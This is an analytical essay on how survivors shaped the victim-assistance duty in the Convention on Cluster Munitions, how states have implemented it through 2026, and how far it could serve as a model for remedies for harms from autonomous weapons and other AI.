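# Victim Assistance in the Convention on Cluster Munitions as a Model for Remedies for AI Harms

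## How survivors helped to write a weapons treaty, 1997–2008

The Convention on Cluster Munitions is a treaty that 107 states negotiated in Dublin in May 2008, and it came into force in August 2010. It bans cluster munitions and requires member states to destroy their stocks, clear contaminated land and help people harmed by the weapons. This duty to help, which lawyers call "victim assistance", is rare in disarmament law, and survivors of cluster munitions took part in the talks that produced it. Some campaigners and scholars have since proposed similar duties towards people harmed by artificial intelligence, in weapons and in civilian life. How far the precedent supports these proposals depends partly on how the duty came about.

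A cluster munition is a bomb, rocket or shell that opens and scatters smaller explosives, called submunitions, over a wide area. Borrie's history of the treaty, *Unacceptable Harm* (2009), describes a French artillery shell that held 63 submunitions of 244 grams each and spread them over 10,000 to 18,000 square metres, or roughly one and a half to two and a half football pitches. Many submunitions fail to explode on landing. In *Implementing the Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2010), a collection from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), UN mine-action official Chris Clark explains that they lie on the ground or as much as 50 centimetres under it, hang in trees, sit on roofs and, in towns, often come to rest inside houses. Armies tend to strike the same target several times, so the contaminated areas overlap and clearance teams cannot tell where they end. A farmer or a child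 may set off a submunition years later. By February 2008 the disability charity Handicap International had detailed records of nearly 14,000 casualties in at least 25 countries, according to its press release *Survivors successfully pressure states to sign up to cluster bomb ban* (2008). Civilians made up 98 per cent of the confirmed victims.

Suppose a submunition from a war forty years ago takes off a farmer's leg. Reparation is owed by a wrongdoer, so someone must first establish which state dropped the weapon and that it broke the law in doing so. Victim assistance requires neither step. The state where the farmer lives owes medical care, rehabilitation, psychological support and help in returning to work and community life. The farmer gets help sooner, at least on paper, but the state that pays may be poor and may itself have been the one bombed.

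Markus Reiterer, the Austrian diplomat who led the work on this part of the treaty, writes in the UNIDIR collection that the drafters based the Convention's definition of a victim partly on the UN's 2005 principles on reparation. Those principles define a victim as someone who suffered injury, economic loss or impairment of rights through a gross violation of human rights law or a serious violation of the laws of war. The drafters kept the list of harms but dropped the requirement of a violation, so a person qualifies as a victim if the use of cluster munitions caused the harm.

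### A weak clause in 1997

Survivors first got victim assistance into a disarmament treaty in 1997, eleven years before the Convention on Cluster Munitions. *The origins and influence of victim assistance* (2022) traces the idea across several treaties, beginning with the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, which outlawed anti-personnel landmines. Jerry White and Kenneth Rutherford, who had both survived landmine explosions, set up the Landmine Survivors Network in 1996 so that the International Campaign to Ban Landmines would represent survivors fairly and take up their demands. They met indifference or opposition from some governments and some fellow campaigners. Rutherford recalled having to fight the habit of treating survivors as "poster children" for the harm mines do.

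In February 1997, a civil society conference in Mozambique called for assistance to survivors. That June, negotiators in Brussels saw the first draft treaty, which had no such provision. The Network, Handicap International, Medico International and the Jesuit Refugee Service responded with a strongly worded statement, and before the meeting ended they had gained the support of South Africa and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Other allies joined in the following months. The final treaty included a paragraph on assistance in its preamble and Article 6(3), which requires each state "in a position to do so" to help care for mine victims, rehabilitate them and support their social and economic reintegration.

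Those six words badly weakened the clause, because they let any government, whether a rich donor or a mined country, decide that it was in no position to help. The clause also gave no steps to follow. In 2004, states fixed some of these problems with the Nairobi Action Plan, a non-binding programme that added psychological support and data collection and placed responsibility first on the states whose own citizens were suffering.

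The cluster munition negotiators also drew on the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (CRPD), which the UN adopted in December 2006. The CRPD recognises disabled people as holders of rights that they can claim, whereas earlier international instruments had treated disability as a medical defect and disabled people as objects of care. It also obliges governments to "closely consult with and actively involve" disabled people, through their own organisations, in decisions that concern them. Landmine survivors also lobbied in the CRPD negotiations, arguing for peer support, which appears in the convention's article on rehabilitation, and for an article on armed conflict and other emergencies.

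### From Oslo to Dublin

ReliefWeb's *The Oslo Process* (2017) recounts how the wars in Afghanistan in 2001–2002, Iraq in 2003 and southern Lebanon in 2006 turned opinion against cluster munitions. In February 2007 Norway gathered governments in Oslo, outside the UN's usual disarmament forum, and 46 of them committed to a treaty by the end of 2008. Their declaration, reprinted in the Dublin Diplomatic Conference's *Final Document* (2008), paired the ban with a framework to ensure "adequate provision of care and rehabilitation to survivors and their communities". Victim assistance was therefore part of the plan from the start, whereas landmine survivors had to fight to add it late to the landmine treaty.

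Victim assistance was the first topic on the agenda at Lima in May 2007, according to ReliefWeb's *Stage 2 of the Oslo process*, and the discussion text had an article on it. Accounts of that article conflict. Reiterer remembers "very humble beginnings", in which states would merely "endeavour" to give some assistance and human rights were not mentioned. *The origins and influence of victim assistance* says the Lima text did include human-rights language, probably under the CRPD's influence. The text defined only one term, and several delegations, including Germany's, suggested that words such as "victims" might need defining too, according to Disarmament Insight (2007), a blog that followed the talks.

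In October 2007 the affected states met in Belgrade and unanimously accepted responsibility for the victims on their own territory. Reiterer writes in his UNIDIR article that they did so because a state is already responsible for the well-being of the people on its soil, and because possible donors had made clear commitments to help. The promise of help made a firm duty acceptable to poor countries.

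The next draft, the *Vienna Discussion Text* (2007), dated 14 November, reflected the change. Under its Article 5, each state "shall" adequately provide for victims, in accordance with human rights standards, and "should" make every effort to collect data about them. Families and communities counted as victims in the preamble. The Vienna conference in December broadly supported this approach, and its president spoke of a consensus that victim assistance should be a legal obligation equal to the treaty's other obligations.

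The New Zealand ambassador Don MacKay, who had earlier chaired the drafting group for the CRPD, prepared a text for the Wellington conference in February 2008. This text became the Dublin Diplomatic Conference's *Draft Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008). It changed the "should" on data to "shall" and contained the first definition of a cluster munition victim, which added social marginalisation to the recognised harms. It still had only one sentence on how a state was to carry out its duty, which was about taking guidelines and good practices into consideration. The Wellington conference sent the draft to Dublin as the basis for negotiation, with a compendium of proposed changes attached.

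Negotiators in Dublin worked out the details within days. The Dublin Diplomatic Conference's *Summary Record of Second Session of the Committee of the Whole* (2008) covers the debate of 20 May, in which some two dozen states spoke on victim assistance and none opposed having the article. Argentina asked for more detail, Norway wanted assistance to be gender-sensitive, and the Philippines wanted a reference to the laws of war. Several delegations took up the ICRC's proposal that states should not favour victims of one weapon over victims of another. The next day fourteen states, twelve of them Latin American, submitted the Dublin Diplomatic Conference's *Proposal for the amendment of Article 5* (2008), which would require governments to draw up a national plan, consult victims and name an office to coordinate the work. The conference president had asked Reiterer to reconcile the proposals,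 and an agreed version was ready by 23 May. This version, the Dublin Diplomatic Conference's *Presidency Text transmitted to the Plenary on Victim Assistance* (2008), replaced the one vague sentence with eight required steps. Disarmament Insight (2008) gave Reiterer "great credit" that week.

Venezuela, the Philippines and Laos, which has tens of thousands of survivors, wanted Article 5 to bind the states that had used cluster munitions. Venezuela warned against a loophole that would let users pass the responsibility to the countries they had bombed. The agreed article places no duty on users as such, so it provides for assistance rather than reparation.

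### Who could speak

Campaigners had unusual access to the negotiations. Because the talks took place outside the UN, the participants could write their own rules. The Cluster Munition Coalition, an alliance of more than 200 non-governmental organisations, and the ICRC both attended the Dublin conference as observers. The rules in the Dublin Diplomatic Conference's Final Document made plenary meetings public unless the body meeting decided otherwise. The same rule applied to the Committee of the Whole, where delegates went through the draft article by article. Speakers needed the president's permission. In practice the president heard the states first and then the observers, who also commented on wording. Some governments tried and failed to close parts of the final negotiations to civil society.

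Observers still could not vote or propose amendments. The conference was to seek general agreement before it resorted to voting, which only participating states could do. Every amendment on the conference's list of documents came from a state, so a campaigner who wanted a clause added needed a government to propose it. On 20 May, for example, Canada spoke before the Coalition did and endorsed the Coalition's idea of a paragraph requiring consultation with victims.

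Individual survivors had fewer opportunities to participate than the Coalition did. They were not allowed to speak in the formal negotiations on the prohibition, and they spent much of the Dublin conference meeting privately with delegations that had doubts about a complete ban.

### The Ban Advocates

Most of those survivors belonged to the Ban Advocates, a network that Handicap International's Belgian section founded in September 2007 with support from Norway, Germany and the Coalition. The network grew out of the charity's research. *Circle of Impact*, published that May, combined casualty records with social and economic profiles of the people and places affected. Stan Brabant, a co-founder, wrote in a guest post for Disarmament Insight that after two years of such work he and his colleagues thought the people for whom the Oslo Process existed should be part of it. They trained a first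 group of ten in Belgrade, drawn from affected communities in Afghanistan, Lebanon, Serbia and Tajikistan. Members from Iraq, Ethiopia, Vietnam and the United States joined later. The members had either been injured themselves or were relatives of people whom cluster munitions had killed or maimed.

They first spoke to a large audience at the Belgrade conference of affected states on 3 October. Sladjan Vučković, who had cleared submunitions in Serbia after the NATO bombing of 1999, described a car riddled with shrapnel, with a child's bag of toys and a milk bottle inside. A delegate later told an outside evaluator, Ruth Mayne, that most people in the room had felt like crying. The delegate said it was lucky that another member spoke next about practical aspects of victim assistance, so the diplomats could compose themselves.

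Two members became especially well known. Branislav Kapetanović, a former military deminer from Serbia who lost all his limbs in a clearance accident, addressed the opening ceremony in Dublin for the Coalition, on the same programme as Ireland's foreign minister and the president of the ICRC. Soraj Ghulam Habib, from Afghanistan, spoke at the opening of the Wellington conference when he was sixteen. A submunition had injured him so badly as a boy that doctors at first advised his father not to try to save him. He told the delegates that people pitied him and took him for a beggar, and asked whether they still wanted to discuss "exceptions" and "transition periods", meaning proposals to exempt some cluster munitions or allow their use for some years after the ban. He also asked for the strongest possible provisions on victim assistance.

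Other members argued for specific clauses. Dejan Dikic asked the Belgrade conference for better data on victims. In Wellington on 20 February 2008, he called for a government focal point, a national plan with timelines, public reports in a standard format and survivors' participation in decisions. That day Dusica Vučković, Sladjan's wife, argued that a victim's family and community are also victims.

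*Recommendations for the victim assistance provisions in a treaty banning cluster munitions* (2007), published by Handicap International (now Humanity and Inclusion), came out of a month of online discussion and a workshop in Paris on 29 October 2007. The seventeen participants included people from the Landmine Survivors Network and its Ugandan counterpart. Their ten recommendations called for victim assistance to be a core obligation with its own article, and for the affected state to be primarily responsible for it, with support from abroad. They also asked for national plans, public reporting, a definition of "victim" that included families and communities, and equal treatment of people disabled by other causes. They preferred "inclusion", the word the Convention uses, to the Mine Ban Treaty's "reintegration", because the barriers lie in society and survivors should not have to do all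 the adapting.

### Did survivors cause the strong text?

Four days before the Convention's adoption, Dikic told a press conference in Dublin that the text was very strong because survivors had helped write it. Some later commentators have also credited the Ban Advocates with helping to expand the provisions. A rough comparison of the successive drafts supports this claim much more strongly for some clauses than for others.

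States promised care for survivors in February 2007 and had a draft article in May, four months before the first Ban Advocates met, so the network did not bring about the article. It did not originate the broad definition of a victim either. The draft of 21 January already covered families and communities, a month before Dusica Vučković gave the speech that Brabant, in the UNIDIR collection, says the definition "echoes". Vučković may have helped to keep that definition in the text.

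The move to a binding "shall" is harder to judge. If Reiterer's memory of Lima is right, it happened between May and mid-November 2007. The Ban Advocates and the bargain between affected states and donors first appeared in the same period, which also included the practitioners' workshop. Dikic asked for data six weeks before the Vienna text, but data collection had been in the Nairobi plan since 2004.

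The list of practical steps is the best case for survivors' influence on the text. When Dikic set out his list at Wellington, the draft treaty had no such steps; the Dublin text of 23 May included the focal point, the plan with timeframes and the duty to involve victims. But according to the footnotes in the fourteen-state proposal at the Dublin Diplomatic Conference, the wording on the national plan came from the draft treaty's own article on clearing land, and the wording on the duty to consult and the focal point came from the CRPD. Rutherford, a survivor who took part in all three negotiations, attributes the differences between the 1997 and 2008 treaties largely to the CRPD. Reiterer's account of the drafting does not mention the Ban Advocates, but that proves little, since Brabant's article about them opens the same issue.

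The more direct testimony that the members changed minds mostly concerns the ban. John Duncan, the British arms control ambassador, wrote to the survivors on the last day in Dublin. He said that he had been unaware of the weapon's after-effects during the Kosovo campaign and that their fortitude had inspired him. His government had strongly opposed a comprehensive prohibition. Mayne's evaluation concluded that such personal contact can help to shift government positions "alongside other factors". Handicap International claimed much more in a February 2008 press release, which credited survivors and committed nations with persuading thirteen states that had sought exceptions to change their position. All thirteen put their names to proposed changes in Dublin three months later, though not every change was hostile.

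Survivors deserve more credit than they would get from the Ban Advocates' record alone, because their work began a decade before that group existed. The Landmine Survivors Network helped to put victim assistance into disarmament law in 1997, despite resistance, and the Lima draft drew on the resulting clause. Its members also lobbied for the CRPD. During the Oslo Process, the Network and Rutherford led the Cluster Munition Coalition's work on victim assistance, so survivors were shaping the campaign's position before any Ban Advocates were trained. The Ban Advocates then pressed for definite steps when the draft lacked them, and made it awkward for diplomats to argue for less. Experienced negotiators, most of whom already wanted a strong article, drafted the text.

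## What Article 5 requires and what states have done, 2008–2026

Article 5 of the Convention requires each State Party to assist cluster munition victims in areas under its jurisdiction or control. Article 2(1) defines victims broadly. It covers people whom cluster munitions have killed or injured, in body or mind, and people who have lost money, become socially marginalised or been substantially hindered in exercising their rights because of the weapons' use. The definition also includes their affected families and communities. If a submunition blinds a farmer, and the farmer's daughter has to leave school to do the farm work, both are victims. Victims can be civilians or soldiers, and they need not be citizens of the country.

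The state must "adequately provide" medical care, rehabilitation and psychological support that suit the victim's age and gender, and it must provide for victims' social and economic inclusion. It must also make every effort to collect reliable data about them. The Convention does not define "adequately". It gives states eight years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their land, with extensions if they need them, but it sets no deadline for assisting victims. A deadline would make no sense for a child who loses a leg and will need new artificial legs for life.

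### Who pays

Article 5 requires the country where the victims live to assist them. The affected states agreed to this at Belgrade in 2007, counting on donors' promises of help. Manufacturers owe victims nothing under the Convention.

Article 4(4) is the only provision aimed at past users. It applies when a state used cluster munitions before it joined the Convention and the remnants lie in another member's territory. The Convention "strongly encourages" the user to help mark, clear and destroy the remnants, and to share any information it has on the types and quantities of munitions it used and the locations of its strikes. Article 4(4) does not mention medical care. The United States, which bombed Laos heavily during the Vietnam War, has never joined the Convention, so even this encouragement does not apply to it. US funding for clearance in Laos is voluntary. DVB (2026), a Burmese news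 outlet, reported that a freeze on US foreign aid in February 2025 disrupted clearance there and in Cambodia.

Article 6 was meant to ease the burden on affected states. It gives every State Party the right to seek and receive assistance, and it obliges each one "in a position to do so" to help others carry out Article 5. The same phrase had weakened the Mine Ban Treaty's clause on victims. In the Convention, it qualifies only the duty to help other countries, so an affected state cannot use it to avoid helping its own victims. A donor can still decide that it is not in a position to give, and Article 6 sets no minimum amount.

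Article 7 requires each member to report within 180 days of joining and then by 30 April every year. The reports must cover progress on victim assistance and the national resources allocated to it. Under Article 8, a member that doubts another's compliance may request clarification through the UN Secretary-General. The Convention gives survivors no way to bring a complaint themselves.

### What the twelve states have set up

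Members have turned these duties into a series of non-binding programmes, each lasting about five years: the Vientiane Action Plan (2010–2015), the Dubrovnik Action Plan (2016–2021) and the Lausanne Action Plan (2022–2026). In July 2026 Laos, the incoming president of the Convention's Third Review Conference, issued the *Draft Review Document on the implementation of the Lausanne Action Plan* (2026). It also issued a proposed successor to the Lausanne plan, the *Draft Vientiane Capital Action Plan on the implementation of the CCM* (2026).

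Twelve States Parties report victims under their jurisdiction or control: Afghanistan, Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Chad, Croatia, Iraq, Laos, Lebanon, Mauritania, Montenegro, Somalia and South Sudan. Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia and Montenegro have no clearance obligations left but must still assist their victims. The table lists the eight steps in Article 5(2) beside the figures in the two July drafts.

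| Step in Article 5(2) | Record of the twelve states |
|---|---|
| (a) Assess victims' needs | Better data, but no count of states |
| (b) Develop, implement and enforce any necessary laws and policies | All 12 have joined the CRPD; no count of domestic laws |
| (c) Develop a national plan and budget, with timeframes | 9 have a plan |
| (d) Take steps to mobilise national and international resources | All 12 have identified needs for outside help |
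| (e) Avoid discrimination among victims, or between them and people injured or disabled in other ways | No figure |
| (f) Closely consult and actively involve victims and their organisations | 9 reported victims' participation in policy in 2025, against 6 in 2022 |
| (g) Designate a government focal point | All 12 have one |
| (h) Strive to follow relevant guidelines and good practices | 8 reported training professionals |

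The states have a fairly good record on institutions. All twelve have an office responsible for victim assistance, and three-quarters have a plan. But Article 5 also requires a budget, and the draft review does not report how many of the plans have one. Without money, an official with a plan can do little more than refer survivors to services that may not exist.

The figures come from governments' own reports, and most cover the period between the members' meetings of 2022 and 2024. Some of the apparent progress may only reflect better reporting. The number of members using a revised reporting form rose from 24 to 46 between the last two reporting cycles, so a state that had consulted survivors for years might only recently have recorded it. Reporting is also incomplete. On average, states submitted 64 per cent of the annual reports due during the review period, and five had never submitted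 their first report.

The rise from six states to nine does not measure survivors' influence, because a government could truthfully report participation after inviting one survivor to one meeting. The draft review describes meaningful participation as uneven, and its figures for the Convention's own meetings are worse, with only one State Party including victims in its official delegation. Survivors can also attend with civil society groups, as the Ban Advocates did during the Oslo Process, so this figure understates their presence. It is still a poor result for a treaty that survivors helped to negotiate, because governments make the decisions and nearly all of them send delegations without a survivor.

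Most of the twelve states reported providing emergency and continuing medical care, and nine reported measures for social and economic inclusion, up from seven in earlier years. These figures record which governments offer some kind of service, but not how many people use it or whether it works. The draft review calls the reports "largely activity-based", with little information on the quality, effectiveness or long-term impact of assistance. For example, a ministry might report that it had opened a rehabilitation centre and trained ten physiotherapists. Judging the centre would also require knowing how many survivors could reach it, how many left with an artificial limb that fitted, and how many still used that limb a year later.

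### Are survivors better off?

The number of people who need help has grown. Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, 87 per cent of them civilians, according to the Cluster Munition Coalition's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2026* (cited in Mines Action Canada, 2026). *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* (2025) recorded 314 casualties for 2024. The 2025 figure was the second-highest annual total since the Monitor began recording (Humanity & Inclusion, 2026).

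This rise is a bad measure of how well Article 5 works, because better hospitals and pensions do not stop an army from firing cluster munitions. Attacks caused 946 of the casualties in 2025, and remnants caused the other 117. Only four of the nine countries where the casualties occurred belong to the Convention: Afghanistan, Iraq, Laos and Lebanon. No government owes assistance under Article 5 to a person injured in Myanmar, Russia or Syria.

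The main users of cluster munitions have also stayed outside the convention. Cluster Munition Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) records use by Russian and Ukrainian forces in Ukraine during 2024 and the first half of 2025, and new use in Myanmar and Syria. Thailand appeared to admit using cluster munitions in its border conflict with Cambodia. The head of Cambodia's mine action centre has since said that Thai forces scattered six to seven million submunitions and affected 349 villages, according to Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Third Review Conference Condemns Cluster Munitions Use* (2026). These figures come from one side of the conflict, but if they are even roughly right, Cambodia will have new victims for many years.

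As of 2025, the Monitor had recorded no reports or allegations of use by any State Party since the Convention's adoption in 2008. The 2026 edition includes reported use in Mali, which is a State Party. The draft review lists eighteen states outside the Convention that produce cluster munitions or reserve the right to do so, including China, India, Russia and the United States, although Türkiye says it has stopped producing them.

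Lithuania left the Convention on 6 March 2025, the first state to withdraw from any multilateral humanitarian treaty banning an entire class of weapons. It had not reported any victims, so its withdrawal did not end any government's duty to care for known survivors. But it weakened the ban and may have reduced the number of countries that feel obliged to help. Nigeria and South Sudan joined in 2023 and Vanuatu in 2025, and the Convention had 112 States Parties in mid-2026. South Sudan's accession brought its victims under Article 5. Thirteen affected states remain outside the Convention, including Serbia, the home country of the Ban Advocate Branislav Kapetanović.

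According to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions: states should uphold ban treaty* (2025), some countries in the Convention increased their assistance to victims in 2024, but many still struggled to provide adequate and accessible services, partly because donor states had cut funding. Chad and Mauritania told other members that they had few resources of their own and that their funding had declined. Somalia reported contributing nothing directly from its own budget, while Iraq, Laos, Lebanon and Bosnia and Herzegovina paid part of the cost. These statements cover all work under the Convention, including clearance, so they do not show how much each country spends on survivors.

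Donors' support tends to be short-term. An average of 23 States Parties provided help each year during the review period, but only about nine made commitments lasting several years. Short-term funding is better suited to clearing one field than to supporting a person who will need rehabilitation for decades. Members have discussed pooled funds but disagree about them, and none reported a new financing mechanism under the Lausanne plan.

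### What a survivor in Laos can expect

Laos has the most to gain from a working system of victim assistance. Xinhua's *Laos calls for shared humanitarian responsibility to heal wounds of war* (2026) reports that aircraft dropped more than two million tons of ordnance on the country between 1964 and 1973, including some 270 million submunitions. About 30 per cent failed to explode, which left an estimated 80 million in the ground. The national clearance operator, UXO Lao, has dealt with 2.08 million items of ordnance since 1996. Even if all of them were submunitions, they would be less than 3 per cent of the estimated 80 million. Laos will therefore have new survivors, as well as ageing ones, for generations.

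On paper, a Lao farmer who loses a leg today is entitled to everything Article 5 promises, and the farmer's family is entitled to assistance too. Laos has a government focal point for victim assistance and a national strategy on unexploded ordnance for 2021–2030, Safe Path Forward III. It has also added its own goal, "Lives Safe from UXO", to the UN's seventeen Sustainable Development Goals. In a statement to the UN, the Lao government credited partnerships with other states and organisations with helping it support survivors. A formal working group brings together officials, donors and clearance organisations, and Laos pays part of the cost of its own work under the Convention.

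It is much harder to establish what assistance survivors receive than how much land has been cleared. In the Phikyai area of Luang Prabang province, which more than 270 conference delegates visited in September 2026, survey teams had confirmed 347.2 hectares as hazardous. Clearance teams had released 119.73 hectares, nearly all of it farmland, and had destroyed 3,461 explosive items. Xinhua's account says the prime minister called for stronger assistance to victims, but it doesn't give the number of survivors in the area, how many have an artificial limb, how far they travel to have it repaired or how many have work. Land is easier to count, but a government that can report released farmland this precisely could also report how many amputees have a limb that fits.

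### How much did the treaty cause?

If the farmer does get a good artificial leg, the Convention might be the reason, but something else might be. All twelve states with victims belong to the CRPD, which gives disabled people rights to health care and rehabilitation whatever caused their disability. Most of the twelve also belong to the Mine Ban Treaty. UXO Lao was set up twelve years before the Convention. A charity or a foreign donor might have paid for the leg without any treaty.

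Article 5 makes its own effects hard to trace. Because a state may not favour cluster munition victims over people disabled in other ways, a ministry that follows the rules will send the farmer to the same clinic as someone injured in a road accident. It should also make its plan for victims part of its existing work on disability and development. This is fairer, and probably cheaper, than building separate services for each weapon, but the clinic's records may not show which patients are cluster munition survivors, let alone which treaty helped them. The July drafts reflect this difficulty. They favour integration but also call on states to make sure that survivors' specific needs are not overlooked in the larger system.

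The case for the Convention's influence is strongest for the institutions, since governments must report on them every year and other members can see who lacks a plan. But the drafters of Article 5 borrowed the focal point from the CRPD, which makes it harder to isolate the Convention's effect. A better test would compare survivors in Laos with survivors in Cambodia and Viet Nam, which also have large numbers of unexploded submunitions but have not joined the Convention. Without such a comparison, the record supports only the conclusion that the Convention probably led some governments to create offices and plans that they would otherwise have created later or not at all. It does not establish whether survivors live better as a result.

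### The plan for 2027–2031

The Third Review Conference met in Vientiane from 14 to 18 September 2026 and agreed a new five-year programme, the Vientiane Capital Action Plan. *New cluster munition action plan shows continuing momentum on climate and environment* (2026), by CEOBS, a charity that studies conflict and the environment, describes several stronger commitments on climate and the environment. The July draft shows what the presidency asked governments to accept on victim assistance, though delegates could still change the wording before adopting the plan.

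The draft condensed the Lausanne plan's seven actions on victim assistance into four, numbered 29 to 32. Action 29 covered data, laws, a "sufficiently resourced" focal point and a measurable national plan with time-bound goals. Action 30 listed care for victims in both rural and urban areas, from treatment before they reach hospital to long-term rehabilitation and support from other survivors. Action 31 dealt with education, jobs, credit and social protection. Action 32 called for survivors to help develop, carry out and evaluate policies that affect them, with assistance for transport, communication and language. Without help with transport, survivors in villages who cannot afford the bus fare could not attend meetings in the capital.

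Action 6 separately extended participation to the Convention's own meetings. It would track the percentage of States Parties that include survivors in their delegations or support their attendance, and the number of survivors or survivors' organisations that speak. If the final plan keeps these measures, governments that don't bring survivors will at least see the figure published. Action 26 again asked little of past users, only encouraging them to join a dialogue about good practice in clearance.

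The draft did less to address the lack of information on results. For risk education, which teaches people to avoid unexploded weapons, states were to report whether people's behaviour had changed. For medical care, rehabilitation and psychological support, the indicators were the percentages of states that reported providing each service, so a government could satisfy them all without stating how many survivors had received care. The draft also proposed that the Convention's president follow up with states that fail for two years to report on stockpiles or clearance, but not with those that fail to report on victim assistance.

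## Proposals to extend victim assistance and survivor participation to AI, 2017–2026

In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, the first treaty to apply the Convention's approach to victims to a different weapon. Article 6(1) requires each member to "adequately provide" assistance to people under its jurisdiction affected by the use or testing of nuclear weapons. It covers the same services as the Convention and again places the duty on the state where the victims live. Kazakhstan, for example, must provide care to people who lived near the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk. Article 6(2) also requires members to work towards cleaning up contaminated areas.

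Article 6 omits most of the Convention's detail on victim assistance. It has no list of steps like the one in Article 5(2) of the Convention, so a member need not name a focal point, draw up a plan and budget, or consult survivors. It also has no duty to collect data and no definition of a victim that covers families and communities. A government could therefore accept all of Article 6 without taking any of the steps that other members could most easily check.

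The nuclear treaty goes further than the Convention in its treatment of past users. Article 7(6) gives any member that has used or tested nuclear weapons a responsibility to help affected members, which is close to what Laos, the Philippines and Venezuela had wanted in Dublin. The clause does not yet bind any state, because none that has used or tested the weapons has joined.

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons came into force in January 2021. At their first meeting, in Vienna in June 2022, its members agreed a non-binding action plan that added several steps from the Convention on Cluster Munitions that the treaty had left out, including focal points, national plans and consultation with affected communities. Kazakhstan has led this work with Kiribati, where Britain and the United States tested nuclear weapons. In March 2025 members were still discussing whether to set up a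 trust fund, and funding has lagged behind planning, as it has under the cluster munitions convention.

### A general recommendation

In October 2019, the British campaign group Article 36 published *The value of 'victim assistance' in international agreements on civilian protection*, which recommends including victim assistance in future agreements on weapons and civilian protection that address humanitarian harm. The paper treats the Convention as the most detailed model, citing its Article 2 for the definition of a victim, Article 5 for the duty to assist victims and Article 6 for international help.

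Because different problems may need different kinds of assistance, the group did not want states to copy the Convention mechanically. It suggested identifying the rights a practice has harmed most and planning assistance around them. It wanted victims involved in international discussions and national policy as "a key first step". It conceded that policy and practice had so far been imperfect.

The Safe Schools Declaration, a 2015 political commitment on attacks on schools and their use by armies, includes assistance to victims. It is an especially useful precedent for AI because it shows that a duty to assist victims can apply to a practice as well as to a type of weapon. In Dublin in November 2022, more than eighty states endorsed a declaration on bombing and shelling in towns and cities that also included a commitment to assist victims. Neither declaration is legally binding.

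A treaty on autonomous weapons systems would fit Article 36's recommendation, although the paper's summary does not mention these weapons. Once activated, they use sensor data to select and attack targets without further human choice. For instance, a drone might circle over an area and attack any vehicle that matched a stored profile.

### What campaigners have borrowed for autonomous weapons

Campaigners for an autonomous weapons treaty often cite the Convention on Cluster Munitions as a precedent, usually for its ban or the way states negotiated it, but they have shown much less interest in Article 5.

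Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020), written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, draws on the Convention's ban but does not propose victim assistance. It proposes a general duty to keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force, and prohibitions on weapons that by their nature operate without it or that select people by data such as weight, heat or sound. The Convention is one of its models for banning development and production as well as use, and for applying the ban in peace as well as war. The proposal's "positive obligations", which are things states must actively do, concern human control over other weapons. It also suggests that reporting, compliance checks and regular meetings might be worth adding.

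Human Rights Watch and the clinic cite Article 5 as evidence that disarmament law already protects dignity and forbids discrimination, and they use this to support a ban on weapons that reduce human targets to sensor data. They acknowledge that the same principles apply to "remedial measures after use", but propose no such measures.

In a 2023 article for Just Security, Bonnie Docherty, the lead writer of that proposal, recommended negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons through a process like the Oslo Process, which produced the Convention on Cluster Munitions. The new process could be independent or run through the UN General Assembly. She listed four advantages of the Oslo Process: a shared goal from the start, a short deadline, rules that allowed voting, and the inclusion of civil society and survivors. She discussed only prohibitions and regulations for the treaty's content, not remedies.

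Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic has since come closer to endorsing remedies in principle. Its *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), based on interviews with fourteen campaigners, describes "preventive and remedial provisions" as a distinguishing feature of the movement that produced the bans on landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons. It counts autonomous weapons among the movement's unfinished work. A treaty that met this description would need some provision for victims, which the clinic's 2020 proposal lacked.

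Stop Killer Robots, the international coalition that campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, published *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* in August 2026. The paper called for negotiations within a one-year limit and a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, but it did not mention victim assistance or remedies. The coalition did ask states to take up other issues outside the existing talks, so the omission does not necessarily mean it opposes them.

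The most likely explanation is that campaigners hoped to get a ban before there were any victims. Human Rights Watch and the clinic pointed to the 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons, which states adopted before anyone had used the weapons and which needed no clause on survivors. That comparison is harder to make now. Stop Killer Robots reported in August 2026 that armies were deploying autonomous weapons, for example in Ukraine.

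Campaigners also warn of an "accountability gap", in which a commander could not foresee what an autonomous weapon would do, a programmer never chose the target, and a court might find neither liable. Human Rights Watch and the clinic treat this gap as a reason to require human control. It also supports victim assistance, more strongly than they seem to have noticed. Reparation is least reliable where responsibility is hardest to prove, which is a reason to help victims without first finding someone at fault.

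### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. The treaty's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. From 2024 to 2026, its Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) drafted elements of a possible instrument. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, was provisional, and no part of it would count as agreed until the whole text was agreed.

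The draft's section on accountability covered who is responsible for an attack. In a March statement to the group, Stop Killer Robots (2026) welcomed a paragraph under which responsibility cannot pass to machines, and stressed that chains of command must always be human. Such a rule might help a bereaved family seek reparation from the state that launched the weapon, but it would not oblige any government to provide an artificial limb or counselling while the family tried to prove its case.

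In August, the ICRC's *Working paper on critical elements for inclusion in a legally binding instrument* (2026) recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and limiting the targets of all others to objects that are military by nature. These were the main additions the ICRC proposed, and neither concerned victim assistance. The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, its chair told a preparatory meeting (United Nations, 2026).

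The CCW's review conference in November then had to decide how to follow up on the group's work. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on binding rules. The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", though she acknowledged that others might view it less favourably.

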